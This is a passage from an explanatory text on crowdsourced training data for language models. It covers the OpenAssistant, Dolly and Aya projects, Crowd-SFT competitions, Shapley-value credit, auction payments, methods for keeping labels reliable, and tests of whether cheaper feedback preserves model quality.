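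Writing answers took more effort, so it earned more points. The website held back many of these points until other volunteers had rated the answer, and deducted points for spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they received. Checking took a lot of labour. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks but wrote only about 153,000 of the messages (models wrote the rest), so most tasks were probably labelling and ranking.

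Databricks ran its contest because it had trained the first version of Dolly on output from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to build a competitor, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi describes a "gamified" process in which employees wrote examples and improved their colleagues'. According to Search Engine Journal, employees who answered an existing question had to rephrase it, and were to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. Ghodsi acknowledged that the workforce was mostly male and included very few doctors or musicians.

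Aya contributors wrote 138,844 new examples and edited another 65,270. A new example earned two points and an edit up to three. These points rewarded quantity, so halfway through the project Singh and colleagues added a quality score, the average rating that other contributors gave a person's work. Contributors then submitted more examples, with longer answers. The added length does not prove that quality improved, because the score's guidelines told people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Longer examples did get slightly higher approval from reviewers (correlation 0.27).

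Open invitations produced uneven crowds. In 12 of Aya's languages, five people or fewer wrote everything, and the Zulu and Sindhi data each came from one person. Another contributor submitted 3,684 entries in which the "prompt" was a piece of text and the "answer" was its continuation. OpenAssistant also got much of its data from a few very active users. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89% of its annotators were male, with a median age of 26, though these figures probably come from a survey that only 270 people answered.

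### What models gained from the crowds' writing

Kilcher and colleagues trained several models on the OpenAssistant data. Scores on standard language-understanding tests were mixed, although they report consistent improvements. Falcon-40B rose from 72.3 to 74.0, but Pythia-12B stayed at 60.3. RLHF did not reliably improve on SFT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this was because their reward model was trained on off-policy data, rankings of replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's was trained on rankings of the model's own responses.

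*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) makes a fairer comparison with model-written data by training the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each of 12 datasets. The win rates are against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The average in the last column covers that win rate and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and multilingual question answering.

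| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks staff | 15,011 | 13.7% | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Mostly volunteers | 34,795 | 58.1% | 36.9 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 21.9% | 29.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 63.1% | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT | Various models | 168,864 | 70.5% | 42.0 |

Models trained on the OpenAssistant volunteers' data came close to the win rate of those trained on GPT-4's data, with fewer examples, and did far better than those trained on Davinci-003's. Some of the difference between OpenAssistant and Dolly may come from length. OpenAssistant's answers were more than twice as long as Dolly's, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4, as the judge, strongly favoured models that used more distinct words. About a quarter of the test prompts also came from OpenAssistant's evaluation set. On the other tests,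 training on OpenAssistant data lowered the multilingual question answering score from 43.2 to 33.4, and training on Dolly data lowered the general reasoning score from 39.3 to 28.4. The best average, 45.2, came from a mixture of human-written and model-written datasets. Databricks acknowledges in its documentation that the *Dolly* model was not state of the art.

Aya's effect is harder to isolate. Besides examples, contributors wrote templates, sentence patterns that turn every entry in an existing dataset into a prompt and an answer. According to *Aya Model* (2024), these templates supplied 18.9 million training examples in 51 languages. A small amount of writing therefore produced a very large number of examples, although those from the same template all resemble each other. The finished model trained on the templated data, the crowd's own examples and several other datasets, so we cannot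 tell from its scores what the crowd's 204,114 examples added.

### Crowd data since 2025

More recent projects often leave most of the writing to models, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a growing trend. For *Soro* (2026), a model for the Tajik language, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples from school textbooks, Wikipedia and other references. Native speakers then checked several hundred of them for factual errors, unnatural language and the wrong tone. Volunteers would have been hard to find, as Aya had only one registered user in Tajikistan. People did more of the work for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, writing or adapting 38,106 of the 77,574 training instructions.

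The old crowd data is still in use. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used a random sample of 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2, a collection that includes OpenAssistant.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, offer a clue about which demonstrations are worth collecting. They trained ten base models on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets, none of them from these three crowds. LIMA, a small and carefully curated set of mostly human-written answers, helped less than Alpaca and UltraChat, which models wrote. The best predictor of improvement was low perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the base model finds a text:

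perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ | earlier tokens) )

Here T is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each one 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A team can calculate perplexity before training, but should be careful about discarding every example with a high score. A Zulu speaker's account of a local custom may be unfamiliar to the model because no other dataset contains it, which is a good reason to ask a crowd for it.

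### Crowd-SFT: groups that compete

OpenAssistant and Aya pooled their contributors' work into one dataset. Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd-SFT*, propose a competition instead, in which the crowd improves a model over many rounds:

1. Divide the users into groups.
2. Give each group a copy of the current model to fine-tune with its own feedback.
3. Compare the copies and make the best one the base for the next round.
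4. Give every user points according to their group's rank. With three groups, members of the best group get 3 points each, the next group's members get 2, and the last group's get 1.
5. Form new groups and repeat.

To simulate this, Sotiropoulos and colleagues represent the model and each user's preferences as points in space. Fine-tuning moves a group's copy part of the way towards the group's centre:

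M′ = M + d(C − M)

M is the current model, M′ is the group's new copy, and d is the size of the step. C is the average of the group members' preferences, in which users with more points count for more.

Suppose the model starts at (0, 0), the target is (1, 1) and d is 0.5. The starting distance to the target is 1.41. One round with three groups gives:

| Group | Centre | New copy | Distance to target | Points per member |
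|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.86 | 3 |
| Second | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1) | 1.20 | 2 |
| Third | (−0.2, 0.8) | (−0.1, 0.4) | 1.25 | 1 |

The model at (0.5, 0.3) becomes the next base. If the groups and their centres never changed, the first group would keep winning and the model would settle at (1, 0.6), still 0.4 from the target. Forming new groups gives the model new directions to move in.

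The other two groups' feedback does not affect the model in this round, although their members still earn points. If the groups are the same size, two-thirds of the round's work goes unused. Choosing the best copy in Crowd-SFT must therefore improve the model enough to make up for the unused demonstrations.

### Points and Shapley values

A fair payment would reflect how much each person improved the model, which is hard to work out when contributions overlap. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide the credit. A person's Shapley value is the average improvement in the result when that person joins the project, taken over every order in which people could have joined.

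For example, suppose Ana and Ben write similar cooking demonstrations, and Chloe writes some about mathematics. Either set of cooking demonstrations alone raises the model's score by 4 points, but having both adds nothing more. Chloe's demonstrations add 2 points whichever others are included. Ana joins before Ben in half of the possible orders, adding 4 points in those and none in the rest, so her Shapley value is 2. Ben's and Chloe's are also 2, and the three values add up to the full improvement of 6 points. If contributors were credited only with what the model would lose without them, Ana and Ben would each get nothing.

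Calculating exact Shapley values requires a result for every possible combination of people. Three people have 8 combinations, counting the empty one, but 50 people have about 10¹⁵, and a language model would have to be trained separately for each. Points take very little computation by comparison, because the competition has already ranked the groups. Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore use Pearson correlation to check whether points follow approximate Shapley values. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line.

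Even a perfect correlation would not make the payments fair, because a fixed amount paid to everyone does not affect the correlation. Over 100 rounds with three groups, the most successful user can earn 300 points, but somebody who contributes nothing useful still gets at least 100. If points were money, that person would earn at least a third as much as the best contributor.

### Fine-tuning towards an emotion

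The first of the two Crowd-SFT experiments trained real language models, but on stored Reddit comments instead of feedback from users. The comments came from GoEmotions, a dataset that people had labelled by emotion. A classifier turned each comment into 28 numbers, one per emotion category. For each category, Sotiropoulos and colleagues took the highest-ranking comment and its 100 nearest neighbours. They used the neighbours' average position as the target and the neighbours themselves as the training data.

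As a baseline, Sotiropoulos and colleagues trained a single model on all 100 comments. For the competition, they trained three copies, each on a third of the comments, and the copy whose output was closest to the target became the next base. They then removed the winning copy's comments from the pool and divided the rest among three new copies. To measure the results, they prompted each model 50 times with "Write a Reddit comment" and averaged the distance from the target.

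After three rounds, the competition's winner was closer to the target than the baseline by 20.04% for disappointment, 5.24% for nervousness and 55.37% for neutral comments. These three categories were chosen because they were the baseline's best, median and worst cases, though not necessarily in that order. The competition also did better than the baseline in all the other categories.

The winning model had trained on only about 70 of the 100 comments (33, then 22, then 15), so selection may have compensated for the unused data. But the winner also trained in three stages instead of the baseline's one. A third model trained in three stages without competition would have shown which change mattered. Luck could also explain part of the gain, since the lowest of three noisy distances tends to be lower than a single one. The experiment measured only the emotional tone of short comments, so it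 provides no evidence that the model became more helpful, truthful or safe.

### Three ways to group users

The second experiment was a simulation and trained no language model. It used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset to represent each user as a point, with one dimension for each film genre. Another point stood in for the model and moved according to the formula above. The target was the point of one randomly chosen user. In each of 100 rounds, the copy closest to the target normally won, but a wrong copy won 5% of the time to imitate human error.

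Sotiropoulos and colleagues compared three ways to form groups:

- Random grouping gives every user an equal chance of joining each group.
- ε-greedy grouping starts at random and then increasingly favours users with more points.
- Interleaved grouping ranks users by points, splits them into a high and a low half, and draws from the halves alternately to balance the groups.

They combined each grouping method with three measures of closeness: straight-line distance, the sum of the differences along each dimension, and the dot product, which is higher for movement in the target's direction. They tested 20 settings, with 10 to 100 users and two to five groups, and ran each 50 times. The table shows how often each grouping method was part of the best combination. It gives ranges because they do not list the best combination for a few settings.

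| Grouping | Model ended closest to target | Points followed Shapley values best |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 to 5 of 20 | 11 or 12 of 20 |
| ε-greedy | 15 to 18 of 20 | 0 or 1 of 20 |
| Interleaved | 0 to 3 of 20 | 8 or 9 of 20 |

In the table, favouring successful users usually brought the model closest to the target, while random and balanced groups gave fairer points. This is a narrower result than Sotiropoulos and colleagues' conclusion that randomness improves both the model and the fairness of the points. The difference in fairness makes sense, because a user who keeps joining strong groups collects points that partly belong to the others. Straight-line distance also had an advantage as a selection measure, since the experiment used the same distance to score the final model.

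Under every combination of methods, the points became less accurate as the number of users grew. Increasing the number of groups improved accuracy, but not enough to offset the loss. This is a serious weakness for a method meant for open crowds, since the largest simulation had only 100 users and OpenAssistant had more than 13,500.

### What a trial with people would need

Both experiments assume that somebody can measure how far each copy is from a known target. In the film simulation, a team with that information could move the model to the target without asking a crowd. The choice of target also affects how much each user's contribution counts, because users whose tastes differ from the target's tend to earn fewer points, and points add weight. A project that uses a crowd to represent more people could therefore favour those who already agree with the organisers.

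A real trial would have to replace the target with human judgement. Suppose it runs for ten rounds with three copies, and each round independent judges compare each copy with the current base on 200 prompts. That makes 6,000 comparisons, which would cost $4,020 at $0.67 each. Each win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is probably too wide to separate copies trained on similar demonstrations. The same money would buy about 4,000 demonstrations at $1.00 each.

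Several copies also need more computing resources than one, though not always several times as much. If three groups divide the demonstrations, training all three copies takes about as much work as training one model on everything. The extra resources go to storing the copies and generating their test responses. Three full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model need about 48 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the groups share one base model and each trains only a small set of added parameters, 1% of the model's size, the total is about 16.5 GB.

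The most important comparison would be with ordinary SFT on all the demonstrations pooled. Both methods should have the same total budget, including payments and judging, and different people should judge the final models. The unchanged base model should also be included in every round. Otherwise, the least bad copy wins even when every group has made the model worse.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues assume that users are honest and leave dishonest ones to future work. Under their points system, one person with ten accounts would collect at least 1,000 points over 100 rounds, more than three times what the best honest user could earn in a contest with three groups. Verifying identities and giving no points to groups that fail to beat the base model would reduce this advantage. Assigning users to groups at random would make it harder for friends to work together, and judges should not know which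 group trained which copy of the model.

A dishonest group could also write excellent answers on most subjects and slip in a few that recommend a particular product. If its copy won, the bad examples would influence the next base model, and a general test might not reveal them. Somebody should inspect the winning group's demonstrations before the next round. Checks on individual workers would also help, especially now that a contributor can have a chatbot write an answer in seconds.

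### Auctions for answers

Payment could also come from an auction. In a Vickrey auction, buyers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them.

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) applies this idea to preference data, with language models as the bidders. Four models answer a prompt and declare the quality of their answers, which the method assumes is proportional to length. The two longest answers form a preference pair, and the models that wrote them each receive a payment equal to the length of the second-longest answer. If the answers have 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens, the two winners receive 300 each and the others receive nothing.

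This payment rule does not ensure that honest bidding is every model's best strategy, although Zhang and Duan argue that it is. The second-place model sets its own payment, so padding its answer from 300 tokens to 399 would raise the payment to 399. A standard auction with two winners avoids this problem by basing the price on the best losing bid. Paying people for length would be even worse, since Aya's contributors readily wrote longer answers when the scoring encouraged it.

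Zhang and Duan tested the method on stored answers from UltraFeedback instead of holding an auction. They used GPT-4's scores as the declared quality and paired the best answer with the second-best, whereas the usual method pairs the best answer with a random one of the other three. The auction-style pairs gave the better model after DPO on a quarter of the data, but the random pairs did with more data. When pairs with a large gap in quality were given more weight, the auction-style pairs did about as well as the other two versions, with win rates of 49% and 50% against them on the full dataset.

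The experiment measured cost as the number of tokens in the chosen answers. Better answers tend to be longer, so the auction-style pairs also used more tokens on average, and their advantage was limited to small budgets of around 15 million tokens. Because it counted only tokens, the experiment did not test the payment rule or show that it saves human labour.

An auction for human demonstrations would work better if people named a price before writing, so that losing bidders did no unpaid work. Suppose four people ask for $3, $4, $6 and $9 to answer a prompt, and the team wants two answers. It hires the two lowest bidders and pays each of them $6, the lowest losing bid. Neither can raise that payment by asking for more, and asking for more than $6 would lose them the job. The team pays $12 for work that the two would have done for $7, and the extra $5 is the cost of getting honest bids. The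 team would still need to check the answers, because the people who ask for the least money may not be the best writers.

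## Keeping crowd labels reliable

Even honest, careful contributors sometimes pick the wrong response. The usual safeguard is to have several people label the same item and take the majority answer. If each person is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three people is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five people, it rises to 83.7%. But collecting three labels per item triples the cost, so the same budget covers a third as many items.

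### More items or more labels per item

At $0.67 per label, $2,010 buys 3,000 labels. A team could spread them in these ways:

| Labels per item | Items | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 784 | 216 |
| 5 | 600 | 502 | 98 |

For a test set, it is usually better to collect one label on each of many items than several labels on each of fewer items. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study how to tell which of two classifiers is more accurate, a problem much like choosing between two reward models. They prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier.

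When comparing two models, putting single labels on three times as many items can work better than taking a majority of three labels on each item. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the models. If each label is right 70% of the time, the measured gap is 40% of the true gap with single labels and 56.8% with majorities of three, which is 1.42 times as large. But testing on three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which outweighs the benefit of voting. Single labels can lose this advantage if the raters' mistakes favour the worse model, if voting mostly corrects mistakes that hurt the better one, or if new items are expensive. Models can write response pairs cheaply, so item cost matters mainly when specialists have to write the prompts.

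Studies of real ratings also favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. In a simulation with emotion labels, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading the budget over more items did better in all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant in 14.

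The evidence on training data is more mixed. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, concludes that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if workers' accuracy is above a threshold. Dorner and Hardt cite an older study in which repeated labels worked better for decision trees when the labels were very noisy, and a 2021 study in which single labels worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise. Single labels are therefore a reasonable default for training too, unless the raters are inaccurate or the team has run out of new items.

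A team that collects several labels per item should store them all. If two people choose response A and one chooses B, training a reward model on all three labels pulls its predicted probability that people prefer A towards 67%, while training on the majority answer pulls it towards 100%. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions, majority voting multiplies the variance of the estimates by √m, where m is the number of labels per item, so with nine labels the variance is three times as large. But majority voting is safer when the model's assumptions about how people choose are wrong.

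Collecting more labels per item becomes worthwhile when people really disagree and the team wants to measure by how much. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated model comparisons based on datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for a reliable comparison with at least one of the measures tested, but getting by with the fewest labels almost always required more than ten raters per item. A team might use 50 items with 20 raters each. Having many raters per item helped most with measures that compare the whole spread of answers. These results do not conflict with Dorner and Hardt's, which assume that each item has one correct answer.

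### Shared mistakes and agreement

The 78.4% figure also assumes that every item is equally hard. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on half the items and 50% of the time on the other half. The average is still 70%, but a majority of three is right only 73.6% of the time and a majority of five 74.6%, because extra votes don't improve accuracy on the second half. If everyone makes the same mistake on the same 30% of items, for instance by trusting the more confident answer, the majority is right 70% of the time however many people vote.

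Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the effect of shared mistakes among nine language models acting as judges. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent votes, and their accuracy was 8 to 22 points lower than independent voting would have achieved. Human raters may share fewer mistakes, but those with the same training, instructions and background will share some.

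Asking raters which of two responses is more harmful, rather than whether each one is harmful, can remove bias from raters who call almost everything harmful. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) found in simulations that comparisons were less biased than majority votes on single items. Comparisons do not help if raters prefer the wrong kind of response, such as the longer one.

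Teams often use agreement between raters as a measure of quality. Two people who guess between A and B will agree half the time, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If two raters agree 75% of the time and chance agreement is 50%, κ is 0.5. If every item has a right answer and mistakes are independent, two raters who are each right with probability q agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 75% then implies that each rater is right about 85% of the time, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers implies about 75%. These estimates are too high if raters share mistakes, and too low if they disagree because their tastes differ.

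### Checks from hiring to disputes

**Screening.** Personal details are a poor guide to who will label reliably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency. A short sample of the work tests reliability more directly. A small, trained group can be enough. For Skywork's reward model, Liu and colleagues used fewer than 20 trained annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set brought almost no improvement.

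One rater may read "helpful" in the instructions as informative and another as supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving concrete examples and asking separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. They also suggest an "unsure" option, since people who have to choose will give an answer even when they have no preference. If many people choose "unsure" on the same item, the item or the instructions may need rewriting.

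**Test questions with known answers** can screen out raters who guess. With 20 two-choice questions and a pass mark of 16, a person who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing. A person who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance, so one failed test should lead to a review rather than dismissal. Because the questions need clear answers, they catch carelessness better than they measure skill on hard comparisons. Raters' standards can also shift over months, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends regular calibration tasks and audits to detect this.

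**Repeated questions.** Showing people an item they have already labelled checks their consistency without requiring a known answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people do not remember their choice. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough, but if someone gives the same answer on 16 of 20, the margin of error is still about 18 percentage points. This many repeats can identify people who answer almost at random, but cannot rank the rest. Repeats also miss anyone who misreads the instructions the same way every time.

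**Weighting by accuracy.** A team can estimate raters' accuracy without any known answers by using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match those answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

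In the simplest version, a rater with accuracy q has a weight of log(q / (1 − q)). Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so if the first chooses A and the others choose B, the method chooses A with 80% confidence. The full version estimates each rater's error rates separately for each answer, which can reveal someone who picks the first response too often. But it has no outside evidence about which answers are right, so if most raters share a bias, it will treat them as accurate and give less weight to those who don't.

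This method normally needs more than one worker to label the same items. Khetan's method needs only one label per item because it compares each worker's labels with the predictions of the model being trained. Both methods require a record of who made each label, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that RLHF datasets do not reliably include this.

Projects can also collect extra votes only on the items that need them. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a rule that collects labels on an item until confidence in the answer passes a threshold or the item reaches a maximum number of labels. With three raters, a simple version asks two people and brings in the third only if they disagree. This always gives the same answer as a vote of all three. If each rater is right 70% of the time, it needs an average of 2.42 labels per item, 19% fewer than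 asking all three every time.

**Adjudication.** An expert can settle the disagreements instead. Two people who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of items. If an expert labels those items for $10 each and is right 95% of the time, the total cost averages $5.54 per item across the whole set and overall accuracy rises to 88.9%. The expert never sees the 9% of items on which both people made the same mistake, so a random sample of the agreed items should go to the expert too.

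### Workers who use a language model

Several of these checks stop working if raters let a chatbot choose for them. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and others put the share at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to copy and paste. These figures come from writing tasks and much weaker models, so they are weak evidence of how many people now use a model to choose between two responses.

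Paying workers for accuracy becomes less effective as the assistant improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses workers who see an assistant's suggestion and decide how carefully to check it. If the assistant is wrong with probability p and the worker catches a share q of its mistakes, the final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q).

The table shows the smallest payment per correct answer that makes checking worthwhile for a worker, assuming that checking catches 80% of mistakes and takes effort the worker values at 20 cents.

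| Assistant's accuracy | Accuracy with checking | Payment needed per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | $2.50 |
| 99% | 99.8% | $25 |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | $250 |

Yin and colleagues prove that when payments rise linearly with accuracy, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complex rules based only on accuracy also need payments that grow without limit. Ordinary test questions have the same weakness, because the assistant usually answers them correctly too. Rewarding agreement between workers is no better, since people who copy the same assistant will agree.

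The team's remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a small, random share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of suggestions are planted errors, a worker who checks everything catches 4 of them per 100 tasks. A $5 bonus then averages 20 cents per task, which covers the 20 cents of effort that checking takes, whether the assistant is right 90% or 99.9% of the time. The team also pays for the planted tasks, which produce no new labels.

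This works only under certain conditions:

- The team must control the assistant's suggestions. If workers use their own chatbots, it has to find items that those chatbots get wrong, which may differ from the rest of the data.
- Planted items need a known right answer, so they do not suit questions of taste or values.
- Workers must not be able to recognise planted errors without checking. Real mistakes that the assistant made earlier are the hardest to spot.
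- Workers must know about the bonus and respond to it roughly as the theory predicts.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea with simulated workers. They combined planted errors with a rule that chose which items people should label, and reached the same precision with about 80% less money on survey data and 70% less on protein data. The simulated workers followed the effort formula built into the method, but the method still did better than the alternatives when they made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. A trial with real workers would need to measure whether the bonus makes them check more carefully.

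### Filtering out inconsistent raters

A team that finds unreliable raters may want to remove their labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

To measure raters' inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues first had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of the person's scores on that theme by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's scores. They then split the raters at the median inconsistency, repeatedly drew five people per prompt, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

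The paper's appendix does not clearly support the 18.6% figure. It reports that using only the more consistent half of raters changed the judgement on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both tests. The paper also reports that filtering shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

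More seriously, the measure does not test whether people answer the same question in the same way. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts of varying severity, so a person who scores mild and dangerous privacy prompts differently will look inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 will look perfectly consistent. The raters with less varied scores also gave higher harm ratings, so the filter favours stricter judgements, and nobody knows whether those are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether filtering improves a reward model.

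Their evidence from repeated items is more convincing. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of paired ratings for prompts with nearly the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

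### Mistakes and minority views

Repeated questions also help to separate mistakes from real disagreement. If people held the same views and differed only through random mistakes, they would agree with each other as often as with their own earlier answers. Suppose raters repeat their own choice 90% of the time but agree with other people only 70% of the time. If mistakes are independent, two people would differ on about 25% of the items even if neither made any mistakes. Some of that difference may come from reading the instructions differently, so the team should ask a few people to explain their choices before treating it as a difference in values.

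Majority voting hides such differences. Suppose 20% of people consistently prefer a cautious answer to some questions and 80% prefer a direct one. With one random rater per item, 20% of the labels favour caution. If three raters vote on each item, the share falls to 10.4%, and with five it falls to 5.8%. Weighting raters by estimated accuracy can reduce it further, because consistent disagreement with the majority counts as error. Test questions have the same effect if the "known" answers are really the team's opinions.

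PluriHarms recorded who its raters were, so Li and colleagues could look for patterns in the disagreement. People with more experience of online abuse tended to rate harm higher, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to rate it lower. These traits and three psychological factors explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Most of the variation came from the prompts. Even so, safety models predicted individual judgements significantly better when Li and colleagues adapted them to each person, so a single majority label loses information that a model could use.

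In this dataset, the inconsistency filter probably changes the mix of opinions among raters more than the mix of social groups. It drops many of the people who gave lower harm ratings, but raters' recorded traits barely predict who those people are. A team that checked only the ages and genders of its remaining raters could therefore miss the change. The team should also compare average ratings before and after filtering, and read the items on which the majority view changed.

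PRISM and Community Alignment also record details such as raters' age, gender and nationality. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label from Somewhere* that fixed details like these can miss which part of someone's background matters to a particular judgement. They asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain how their experience had affected their answers. Participants took 32 minutes on average, which cost about £4.80 each at £9 an hour, and some found the reflection emotionally demanding. This method is too slow for thousands of comparisons, but a team could use it on a small sample of disputed items to decide whether those items need clearer instructions, an expert's ruling or a model that can give different answers to different people.

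## Testing whether cheaper feedback preserved alignment quality

A model trained on far fewer labels can be worse even if the team checked those labels carefully. To find out whether it is worse, the team has to compare the trained models, and it should decide what would count as a failure before it sees any results.

### A procedure for accepting a saving

1. Write down which qualities the cheaper method must preserve and the largest acceptable loss in each. For example, people should prefer the new model's responses to the fully labelled model's at least 47% of the time, and the new model should give harmful answers at most 1 percentage point more often.
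2. Train one model with full human labelling and another with randomly chosen labels at the same total cost as the cheaper method. Keep the starting model, prompts and training algorithm the same, and repeat each run several times.
3. Have people compare the models' responses to prompts that played no part in training, without knowing which model wrote which response.
4. Test general ability, safety and important groups of users or subjects separately, each against its own limit.
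5. Add up the full cost of each method, including computing, engineering and management.
6. Accept the saving only if the total cost is lower and, on every test, even the unfavourable end of the margin of error stays within the limit.

Comparison with a model trained on the fully labelled data shows how much quality was lost by labelling less. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen examples shows whether the selection rule helped. The random baseline should have the same total budget as the selection rule, rather than the same number of labels. If the rule needs $200 of extra computing, the random baseline should get about 300 more labels at $0.67 each.

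Changing the training algorithm along with the feedback method would make their effects hard to separate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that carefully tuned online RLHF can outperform DPO on harder preference data, so a cheaper feedback method tested with a different algorithm could perform better because of the algorithm alone.

The judges in step 3 also need to form their own opinions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that models look better when the reference labels come from people who have reviewed a model's suggestions. Labels from another model have the same effect. A Llama model scored 0.44 out of 1 against the majority answers of five independent annotators, and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels.

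Management costs can use up much of the saving. In the example of 10,000 pairs, RLTHF cut the labelling bill by about $6,300. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends 30 extra hours running the rounds, the saving falls to $3,300. The trial also needs the full set of labels, so the first project saves nothing. The trial makes sense for a method that a team will use repeatedly.

### How small a loss a test can detect

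The margin-of-error formula for label audits also applies to win rates. With 2,048 test prompts and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin is ±2.2 percentage points. The difference between two independently measured win rates has a margin √2 times as large, or ±3.1 points.

Suppose the model trained on fully labelled data wins 52% of the time against a reference answer and the cheaper one wins 50%. The true difference could be anything from a 5.1-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. A paper might report "no significant difference", but that would not show that the cheaper method preserved quality, because the result is also consistent with a 5-point loss. If the cheaper model had been 2 points ahead, the range would run from −1.1 to 5.1, which would satisfy a 3-point limit on losses but would not show an improvement.

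The margin of error shrinks if both models answer the same prompts and the team compares the verdicts prompt by prompt. If the verdicts differ on 30% of prompts, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.96√(0.30/2,048), or 2.4 percentage points. This calculation requires the individual verdicts, so it can't be done from two published win rates alone.

Comparing the two models' responses directly is simpler. The number of comparisons needed to rule out a win rate more than δ below 50% is roughly

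n = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

This gives two equally good models an 80% chance of passing.

| Largest acceptable shortfall | Human comparisons | Cost at $0.67 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 780 | $525 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | $1,460 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | $3,280 |

Careless judges make this kind of test easier to pass, because random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. If judges are right 75% of the time, a model that should win 44% of comparisons will appear to win 47%. A test that allows a measured win rate 3 points below 50% then allows a real shortfall of 6 points. The team should estimate its judges' accuracy first and tighten the limit accordingly.

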